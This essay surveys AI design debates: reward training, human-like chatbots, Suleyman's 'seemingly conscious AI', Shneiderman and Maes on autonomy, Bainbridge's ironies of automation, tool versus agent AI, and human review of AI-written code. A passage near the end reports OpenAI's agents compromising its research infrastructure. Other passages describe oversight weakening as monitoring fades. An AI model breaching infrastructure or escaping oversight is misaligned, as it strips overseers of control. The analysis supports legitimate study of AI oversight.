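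Training on checkable answers departs further from imitating humans. The developer gives the model a problem with a known solution, such as a mathematics question, or a coding task whose result can be tested. The model makes, say, sixteen attempts, and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four are right, the average score is 0.25. A simple rule subtracts this average from each score, which gives +0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. The program then adjusts the network to make the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The procedure never compares the model's reasoning with a person's, so reasoning that no human would write still scores 1 if the final answer is right.

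The Chinese company DeepSeek showed the effect in 2025 with its R1-Zero model. After the usual training on text, the developers skipped the human-written model answers and trained it directly with rewards. Its score in an American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its written reasoning became hard to follow and mixed several languages. The company addressed this in a later version by reintroducing readable examples.

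Developers do not begin with rewards and leave out human text altogether, because a network with random settings would answer a mathematics problem in gibberish. It would never get a problem right, so it would never earn a reward to learn from. Some games do not present this difficulty. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, began by imitating the moves of strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone and played against itself. Even two players who move at random will produce a winner, so it could learn from its first game. It went on to beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none.

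Hayes and Ford's comparison with the history of flight therefore fits Go rather well but language rather poorly. When a program can score every attempt from the start, a machine can learn without human examples, which may even hold it back. Without such scoring, only imitation has so far produced broad ability, which training with rewards then improves. Programs cannot check much of what people ask language models to write, such as a tactful letter or a fair summary of a quarrel, so human examples will probably remain useful for longer in those tasks.

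None of this makes the Turing test a better goal than it was in 1995. Developers depend on human text, but they usually train the finished model to say that it is an AI, answer at once and show everything it knows. Any of these behaviors would make it lose the imitation game.

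## Should AI systems look and behave like people?

Developers train chatbots to say that they are AI, yet the chatbots still talk much like people. They write "I", apologise for mistakes and express sympathy when users have had a bad day. Although chatbots are trained on human text, their manner is a design choice, because a company can make the same model warm or flat. Giving a robot a face and calling a program a colleague are also design choices.

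Ben Shneiderman thinks designers usually make the wrong choice about whether AI systems should resemble people. He wants computers to look and act like equipment, and he objects most to portraying them as teammates.

### The case against the machine teammate

In 2020, Shneiderman gave three reasons against designing AI systems to resemble people. First, he held that only people can be responsible for what happens, so presenting a machine as a teammate blurs who has to answer for a mistake. Second, he thought that human-like designs waste what computers do best. His example is a rescue robot that sent its operators a written description of the scene, as a person might, when they could have learned more at a glance from a photograph. Third, he regarded people as the creative force in any joint work.

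In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he also predicted that future technologies would be "supertools and active appliances", and said designers should model them on the control rooms of the Mars rovers and the screens of financial traders. Human-like social robots were still novelties, he wrote, and only voice interfaces had succeeded with consumers. He criticized developers who hoped that machines would seem less threatening if they behaved like friends, arguing that computers have no emotions.

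The argument about wasted abilities fits the rescue robot better than it fits today's chatbots. A chatbot can return a chart, a picture or a working program mid-conversation, so designers no longer have to choose between human language and other kinds of output. Conversation also spares people from learning commands. But designers still waste a machine's abilities when they copy human limits along with human language. For example, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues tried to make a chatbot seem more human by varying its response times to resemble a person's delays, although it could have answered at a steady, fast pace (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 2025).

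### What a list of failed products can prove

Shneiderman supports his case with a history of commercial failures. The US Postal Service tried a self-service kiosk called Postal Buddy and dropped it in 1993. Microsoft Bob, released in 1995, replaced the computer desktop with a cartoon house in which animal characters offered help, and Microsoft withdrew it about a year later. Clippy, an animated paper clip introduced in Office 97, interrupted people who had begun to type a letter, and Microsoft left it out of Office 2007. Jibo, a table-top robot that swivelled its round head and danced, went on sale in 2017 for $899, and the company behind it collapsed the following year. Some early cash machines had names and faces, such as Tillie the Teller, but modern ones have neither.

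These cases show that a friendly character does not guarantee sales, but they don't show that the character caused the failures. Most new products fail, including many without characters, and Shneiderman picked his examples because they had failed. Several also had other problems: Bob needed more memory than many home computers had, and Jibo cost several times as much as Amazon's Echo speaker, which has no face. The cash machines are better evidence because banks offered the same service with and without a character, and kept the version without one. A character adds little when a customer already knows what to do and wants to do it quickly.

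A better estimate of what users wanted might have improved Clippy more than removing its human features. Researchers at Microsoft, led by Eric Horvitz, had built a prototype that estimated a user's goals and expertise from recent actions. The released version left out much of this and relied on simpler rules when it offered unrequested tips. As a result, Clippy looked like a helper but had little information about the person it was helping.

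The success of conversational assistants is the hardest fact for Shneiderman's account to explain. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues estimate that more than a billion people use AI systems engineered to mimic human traits. In their first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, and 76% said afterwards that they would prefer an even more human-like AI system. This success rules out the claim that the public rejects machines that talk like people. Like the earlier failures, however, it doesn't establish causes, since people may use the assistants for their answers and only tolerate the human-like manner.

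Shneiderman's forecast has been more accurate for bodies than for conversation. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers, most of them Chinese, shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That was several times the 2024 figure, but many of the robots went to research, teaching and entertainment. Households buy around 20 million disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaners a year. A humanoid can in principle use stairs, door handles and tools designed for human bodies, so its shape may have a practical purpose that Jibo's head did not. Too few humanoids have been sold to tell whether that advantage is worth the cost.

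### Who answers for the machine

Courts and legislators have so far agreed with Shneiderman about responsibility. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A European Union directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can therefore owe compensation for a defect even if it took reasonable care.

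The law could have allowed AI systems to be held responsible, since courts already hold companies responsible and a company is not a human being. But a company has money to pay damages and directors who can lose their jobs or go to prison, while an AI system has nothing comparable to lose. "Only people can be responsible" is therefore better understood as a rule that societies have good reason to keep than as a fact about computers. In 2017, the European Parliament considered departing from this rule. Its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the European Commission to explore a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have had to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission never proposed such a law.

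This doesn't settle how a machine should look or talk. Police officers call their dogs partners, but nobody holds the dogs legally responsible. Shneiderman's argument also depends on the claim that human-like presentation leads people to blame the machine and excuse its makers. He has urged designers to change their language partly for this reason.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested part of that claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave Americans several pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, in a version that either used human terms or avoided them. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the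 AI system by responsibility in cases such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

Among the 718 people who read one of these versions and passed a reading test, human terms made no substantial difference to these rankings and little difference to opinions about losing control of AI, replacing workers or testing for safety. Another group, which read articles warning of catastrophe, did change its views, so the survey could detect a shift. The result weakens the idea that a few misleading words quickly change whom people hold responsible. It leaves open how hearing a system called a teammate every day for years affects nurses or soldiers who must decide under pressure whether to overrule it.

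### People as the creative force

Shneiderman also denied, in Issues in Science and Technology, that machines acting on their own could surpass or replace human creativity. Mathematics provides a strong counterexample. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the Google DeepMind system of that name found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or grids, of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and mathematicians had looked for improvements for decades. Saving one multiplication matters because a program can apply the method repeatedly within much larger matrices.

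In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a computer program, a second program scores each new version, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a method that generations of specialists had missed, which is creative work by any ordinary standard. People had chosen the problem, developed the theory around it and decided how to score the attempts. The example is therefore consistent with a narrower premise, that people decide which problems are worth solving. But apart from remarking that machines lack curiosity, Shneiderman gives no reason why machines that can solve problems should remain unable to choose them.

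Dropping this premise does not strengthen the case for human-like design. A system can search for better algorithms without a face or a friendly manner, and a correct algorithm works no matter who or what found it.

### Partners that model the person

Researchers who study human-machine teams often use "teammate" in a modest sense. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Gary Klein and colleagues started from the premise that people working together must be able to predict and redirect one another and keep track of what they all know. They asked engineers to build machines that make their status and intentions obvious and accept new directions. Shneiderman's own slogan, that people should be in control and computers predictable, overlaps with much of this.

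The two positions differ when the machine redirects the person. A cockpit alarm that tells pilots to pull up before they hit a mountain does what a good colleague would do, though it is a piece of equipment with no face and only a few phrases. So a machine can play part of a teammate's role without looking like one. A designer who took Shneiderman's ban on teammates literally might hesitate to let a machine interrupt at all.

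Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make the most developed case for partnership in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*. The title changes "like" to "with" in the name of Lake and colleagues' research programme, and Joshua Tenenbaum is an author of both. Collins and colleagues want "thought partners" that understand the user, are understandable to the user, and share an accurate picture of the world with the user. A tool can be fast and accurate without any information about its user, but they think a partner needs an explicit model of what the user believes, wants and can cope with.

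One system they describe, CLIPS, helps with tasks such as cooking. Suppose someone says, "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?" The words do not name the dish, so the system has to work out which plan would make the request sensible. It does so with Bayes' rule:

probability of a goal, given the words and actions ∝ probability of the words and actions, given that goal × probability of the goal beforehand

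Suppose that pizza, soup and salad are equally likely at first, and that a cook would be kneading dough in 60% of cases when making pizza, 10% when making soup and 1% when making salad (these figures are invented). If the system sees the cook kneading dough, the probability of pizza rises from one third to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10 + 0.01), or about 85%, and the system can start preparing the tomatoes. CLIPS uses a language model to estimate how likely a person with a given intention would be to say what the cook said, then combines this estimate with the cook's actions and knowledge of what each recipe requires.

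Another system, WatChat, answers programmers who ask why their code produced a surprising result. It searches for a mistaken belief about the programming language that would have led the programmer to expect a different result, then writes an explanation that corrects that belief. Two programmers with the same faulty program could therefore get different explanations. This clearly increases the user's ability, and it may also build skill, because programmers learn what they had misunderstood.

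Collins and colleagues doubted in 2024 that language models trained to mimic human text could do this reliably. They preferred explicit models of the user, a choice that is harder to defend on performance alone now that programming assistants have improved a great deal. Explicit models still have an advantage for control, because people can find and correct false assumptions in them.

Collins and colleagues argue about how a system should work, and their argument doesn't support making it look human. They separate "human-centric" design, which fits how people think, from "human-like" design, and they cite Joseph Weizenbaum's warnings about ELIZA when they ask for a firm line between people and machines. They also concede that "teammate" wrongly implies that the two are equals. Shneiderman could accept most of this. His main disagreement with them should be over how much a machine needs to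 know about its user, because a model that predicts a person's mistakes can also, as they acknowledge, help someone manipulate or spy on that person, a danger that an appliance like a dishwasher does not pose.

### What a human-like manner does to people

A common worry is that people will trust a human-like machine more than it deserves. In the second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a name and a picture of a person, wrote informally and showed a warm interest in the user. The least human-like had a picture of a robot and kept to the facts. All participants knew they were talking to a machine. They then played a game in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to it.

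The human-like version seemed more human, by about 0.4 of a point on a five-point scale, but people entrusted almost the same number of points to both versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out a difference of 0.2 or more. People wrote more to the human-like version, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Brazilians reported more trust in some human-like versions and Japanese participants reported less trust in one, but these differences are uncertain because only about 100 people in each country used each version. The conversations lasted about five minutes and covered harmless subjects such as food. The researchers all did the work at Google, which sells chatbots, and concluded that blanket restrictions on human-like design would be a mistake.

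Other studies find that people who see a machine as more human also trust it more. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested an AI system for decision support and found a correlation of 0.59 between how human the system seemed and people's emotional trust in it. But the design features that made the system seem more human did not directly raise trust in that study either. The correlation may arise partly because people describe a system they already like as human. Subject matter may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people held more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots and trusted the warmer ones more. Personal topics such as relationship advice strengthened the effects on how human the chatbot seemed and how close people felt to it.

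In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured whether people accept a chatbot's wrong answers, which is different from measuring the trust they report or show in a game. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A warm or neutral chatbot answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. For example, it might name Asian elephants when the right answer was bottlenose dolphins. Participants could check the answers with a search engine or another AI system, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

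People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Whether they checked answers depended mainly on their habits and how much they already trusted chatbots, and some never checked. Each person saw only three wrong answers, so the result rests on about 600 cases, and participants received only ten pence per question, which gave them little reason to work hard. The result is still the most direct evidence here for Shneiderman's side, because the warm manner weakened people's judgement when the chatbot was wrong.

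The longest experiment followed people for a month. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults in the UK, who talked to an AI system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed its manner with a steering vector, a list of numbers that captures the difference between replies that seek a relationship with the user and replies that avoid one. As the model produced text, a program added a multiple of this vector to the numbers inside the network:

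new internal state = old internal state + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model behaved as usual. At λ = 1 it joked, displayed emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences, while at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Each participant used the model at one of five settings throughout. The table compares the positive settings with the negative ones.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
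|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Seeing it as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |

The warmer models were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the same month. About 23% of participants came to want the conversations more while enjoying them less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person would follow this pattern.

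These figures compare warm models with deliberately cold ones, so they probably overstate the effect of making an ordinary chatbot slightly plainer. Most participants also still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend. But attachment peaked at a moderate setting, λ = 0.5, and the median model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28. The results give little reason to make AI warm if the goal is to empower people. Participants became more attached and slightly more reliant, but they found the AI no more helpful and ended the month in no better emotional health.

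Kirk and colleagues also suggest that companies might build such models anyway because developers often train chatbots on people's preferences after a single conversation, when a warm manner appeals most. Ratings collected over four weeks would have given developers a different signal.

### Suleyman's line between personality and personhood

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants AI to keep its warm manner without seeming to be a person. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Suleyman (2025) argues that developers could build "seemingly conscious AI" within two or three years, using technology that was already available or nearly so. He thinks such a system would have no inner experience but would imitate consciousness so well that many people would believe it was conscious. The ingredients he lists are fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, claims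 of experience, a sense of self, apparent motives, planning, and freedom to act.

Suleyman worries most about the social consequences. He expects people who believe their AI can suffer to campaign for its rights, drawing attention away from the welfare of humans and animals. He therefore asks companies not to claim that their systems are conscious, and to train them not to say they feel shame or jealousy or want to live independently. He would also build in moments that break the illusion and remind users of the system's limits.

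The month-long experiment supports his premise that a chatbot's manner affects what people believe about it. People who used relationship-seeking models rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 5 points higher on actually being conscious. But his remedy may be too weak. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, instructions stopped the chatbot from claiming a body or emotions, yet 75% of participants still rated it as conscious when asked. Fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness unprompted, so many of those who rated it as conscious may have meant only that it seemed alert and responsive.

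Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, argues in an article on IBM's website that developers may add natural language, memory and empathy for separate, useful reasons, and that these features together then produce a seemingly conscious AI. This contradicts Suleyman's claim that such systems will appear only if someone sets out to engineer them. It also exposes a tension in his own plans, because most of the ingredients he lists for such systems are features he intends to sell. He wants to build the most supportive AI companion imaginable, and he admits that memory and the ability to act make an assistant valuable.

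A second reply concerns motive. *Microsoft AI CEO's "Seemingly Conscious AI Risk"*, a response to a later paper by Suleyman and colleagues, objects that the paper notes its authors' employment at Microsoft without calling it a conflict of interest. Companies would face heavy costs if society decided that AI systems deserved protection, so they have a financial reason to discourage the idea. That does not make Suleyman wrong, but it matters because his rule would remove evidence. He says there is no evidence of consciousness in current systems. But if developers train every system to deny having feelings, its denials will not be evidence of whether it has any, and a future system that could suffer would deny it too.

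Suleyman's rule is easier to defend as protection for users than as a judgment about whether AI is conscious. A company can forbid its chatbot to plead with users who want to log off, because pleading pressures them whether or not the chatbot is conscious. Researchers could still study AI consciousness in other ways, including by testing versions of the model that have not learned what to say about themselves.

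## Should AI systems act on their own?

Whether an AI system should act without asking is a separate question from how it should talk, since a program with no name, face or personality can still send an email or delete a file on its own. Shneiderman has been arguing about this question since the 1990s, and he debated it with Pattie Maes at two user interface conferences in January and March 1997.

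### The debate of 1997

In its press release for the second event, ACM (1997), the computing society that ran the conference, summarized Shneiderman's view that agents work autonomously but most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. He wanted to provide both through "direct manipulation", his 1982 term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect within a tenth of a second, and can undo it.

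The published transcript *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) begins with Shneiderman's demonstrations. One screen plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by how long officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Some of the dots formed lines, which his team at first took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found groups of young people arrested on the same day, in the same county, for drug possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person would notice in such a display.

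Maes defined a software agent as a program that knows its user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change. Her group had built one called Kasbah that traded second-hand goods. A student could tell it to sell a U2 album within two months, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9, and it would haggle with other students' agents. Maes thought people would need this kind of help because the web changed constantly and was too disorderly to lay out on a screen, and because most new users had no training. She also thought people with too much to do have to delegate. She said she wouldn't repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for the job. She would rather tell a mechanic what she wanted and give up control of the details, even though it meant she would never learn about engines.

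Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes said that users must be able to understand an agent and take back control from it, and Shneiderman replied that he could have written her slide himself. He conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, accepting adaptation beneath the surface as long as users could predict the results. A car engine, for example, adjusts itself in many ways, but the driver only has to press the pedal. The two still disagreed about responsibility. Shneiderman feared that talk of autonomous agents would encourage people to blame the computer, whereas Maes thought people should be responsible for their agents, as they are for any other software.

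When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she had deliberately worked on tasks where mistakes would do little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. If an agent suggests the wrong web page, nobody is hurt. Her case for letting software take the initiative was therefore limited to such tasks, which people who cite her as the champion of autonomy tend to forget.

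Eric Horvitz, who led the work on the prototype behind Clippy, responded to the debate by combining the two approaches. His Lookout system helped people schedule meetings from their email. It estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted its help, and weighed the likely gain from acting against the likely harm. In simplified form, the program should act if

p × benefit when the user wanted the action > (1 − p) × cost when the user did not

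Suppose that opening a draft appointment saves 30 seconds if the user wanted one and wastes 10 seconds if not (these figures are invented). The program should then open the draft whenever the chance that the user wants one is above 25%. If it would also send the invitation to ten colleagues, and a mistake would waste ten minutes, the chance has to exceed about 95%. Between those two thresholds, the program should open the draft on its own but ask before sending the invitation.

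### One scale or two

Engineers had usually described automation with a single scale. The best-known version comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles in 1978. Later researchers usually list its ten levels roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them down, or recommends one |
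| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7–9 | Acts, and informs the person always, on request, or only when its program selects the event |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

On this scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman objected that this leads designers to think the trade-off is unavoidable. In *Three Fresh Ideas*, he replaced the scale with two axes, one for human control and one for automation. Four devices show how the two combine.

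| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle | Phone camera |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap | Airbag |

Shneiderman wants most designs to combine high automation with high human control, as a digital camera does, but he accepts other combinations where they suit the job. An airbag, for example, has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, which leaves no time to ask the driver.

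The older tradition was less rigid than this contrast implies. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating a system separately on how far it automates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system could then score high on analysis and low on action, which already allows for much of what Shneiderman wanted.

His two axes are also not fully independent. For any single decision at a given moment, more automation means less control. When a camera sets the focus, for example, the photographer gives up control of it. A device can score high on both axes only because using it involves many decisions, and its designer has automated the ones that users are glad not to make, which vary from user to user.

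A mishap at the second debate shows this. Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent, and Alan Wexelblat was taking pictures with it while they talked. Almost all of the pictures were unusable because Wexelblat didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, usually a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman found this funny but also took it seriously, and shared the blame among himself, Wexelblat and perhaps the manufacturer. The camera belonged in the top right of the grid when Shneiderman used it, but was closer to the airbag when Wexelblat did.

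Control can also be split between people. Some hospital pumps let patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button, but a clinician programs the size of the dose and the shortest interval between doses, and presses in between have no effect. A single axis for "human control" does not show how control is divided between the patient and the clinician.

The axes become linked over time. An override switch gives an operator real control when it is first installed, but an operator who has not touched it for two years may no longer know when to use it.

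### Watching and taking over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer makes mistakes too, and leaves the operators with whatever tasks nobody could work out how to automate, much as Licklider had observed in 1960. Operators usually end up watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

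People are bad at monitoring because their attention fades. Experiments had shown that when very little happens, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an alert operator could not check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the company installed it to decide faster, and from more information, than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" because the company had automated the work out of distrust for human judgement.

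People take over from automation badly for several reasons. Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with few actions, while one who is out of practice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people acquire and keep it by using it. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. The automatic controls may have made matters worse by masking a growing fault until they could no longer compensate for it. And because something unusual has gone wrong, the operator needs more skill than normal.

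Bainbridge added that early automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

Her remedies include letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, training them on simulators, and building automatic systems that fail obviously. She wrote that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even when this is less efficient.

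*AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies Bainbridge's paper to office workers who monitor AI agents. The comparison is only partly right, because Bainbridge thought that taking over was hard mainly when nobody could simply stop the process, as with an aircraft in flight. When stopping is easy and cheap, she recommended having the system shut itself down. Most agents that write software or documents are easy to stop, since pausing them hurts nobody and an earlier version of the work is usually still available. Her argument about monitoring still applies fully to these agents.

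### Whether agents will outcompete tools

One way to avoid these problems is to have the machine advise and the person act. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2011 as "tool AI", with Google Maps as his example. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool shows its calculation to the user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought the tool would be safer and still extraordinarily useful.

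The writer Gwern Branwen disputes this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first posted in 2016. He makes two arguments that people often treat as one.

The economic argument is that users want results, and a person in the middle slows them down. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the original time taken by the part that stays the same

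If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. Human review limits software work in the same way. Suppose a programmer takes eight hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it. An agent that writes the change in ten minutes cuts the total from nine hours to 70 minutes, which is nearly eight times faster. Making the agent even faster could save at most ten more minutes, so any further large saving would have to come from the review.

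People can also make an AI system's results worse. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to their programs and chose among the suggested moves. By about 2007, according to the essay, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. People now mostly help prepare openings.

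The learning argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at, what to try and how long to think. For example, if researchers check the results of a medical trial as they arrive, they can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool by not acting. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting does not help, and enough time to make up for what it loses by experimenting.

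The economic argument is the stronger of the two. Much of the evidence for the learning argument depends on defining "action" broadly enough to include a network focusing on one part of a picture or a training program choosing its next example. A system can do both and still leave every decision in the outside world to a person. Language models also acquired most of their breadth from a fixed body of text, without acting on anything. The learning argument has become stronger since developers began to train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which is how coding agents learn to run a test, read the error and try again.

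Branwen also argues that even if nobody builds agents, tool AI can have much the same effect as an agent when people follow its advice without checking it. Google Maps only gives advice, but so many drivers follow it that it changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. The essay has held up well as a forecast. It is harder to say whether competition also removes human control.

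In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI systems need not act on their own. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and see many options between having a person approve every step and having no control at all. Other industries already use audits, limited permissions, continuous monitoring, and circuit breakers, which halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. They argue that poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to make business sense, and that regulators can further penalize companies that use it. They predict that a growing share of human work will be controlling AI, including specifying what it should do.

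Self-driving taxis are one of their examples. After an accident in 2023, Cruise lost its California permit to carry passengers without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Waymo, which was more careful, expanded. This supports their view of which companies survive, but Waymo's cars have no driver, which supports Branwen's view of where the technology is going.

Several critics, including Scott Alexander and others involved in the *AI 2027* forecast, replied in 2025 that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies. Later that year, some of the forecasters published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor. They agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if it came to match people at practically everything, and that AI should not control critical systems. They still disagreed, mostly about how soon AI might reach that level, and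 so about how long ordinary methods of control would be enough.

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 offer some support to both sides. OpenAI disclosed in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July. The company shut down the service it used to train them, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. A company in a race thus accepted a delay for the sake of control. But limits on one system can push work towards systems with fewer limits. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall in computing.

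### Programming, from completion to delegation

Programmers have gone further than most workers in handing tasks to AI. The code-completion tools that became popular after 2021 suggest the next few lines, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. A coding agent works from a description of what someone wants. It reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and submits the finished change as a "pull request", a proposal that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the product.

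*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) tracked this progress by how long tasks take human professionals. The length of tasks that agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. By September 2026, OpenAI reported that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens when a whole company adopts such agents. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

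| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Output per developer thus rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of developers whose use had not changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12% on adoption and by more as developers used AI more, reaching roughly 1.5 times the earlier level. They estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. The heaviest users tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive people may simply use AI more. The firm paid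 for unlimited use and had many new projects, where gains were larger than in old code, so most companies should expect smaller gains.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved about twice as many as before without comment. As Amdahl's law would predict, review became the slow step once writing code was fast, and late in the study the firm began to let some changes through on automated approval.

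It is less clear that this did any harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Although these measures catch sudden failures, they would miss code that works today but that nobody at the firm understands. Fewer careful reviews also mean fewer chances to notice a fault.

Public software projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Another person reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for a group of heavily automated contributors, the rate was below 30%. But only about half of that group's changes were reviewed in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the gap reflects who these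 contributors are.

Developers also use AI to review code. *Level Up!* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 14% had agents that assign other agents to do the reviewing. Still, 89% checked whether the AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid.

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working unaided completed 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. Bainbridge thought monitoring was the job people do worst, so in this case handing it over may leave people with work they are better at.

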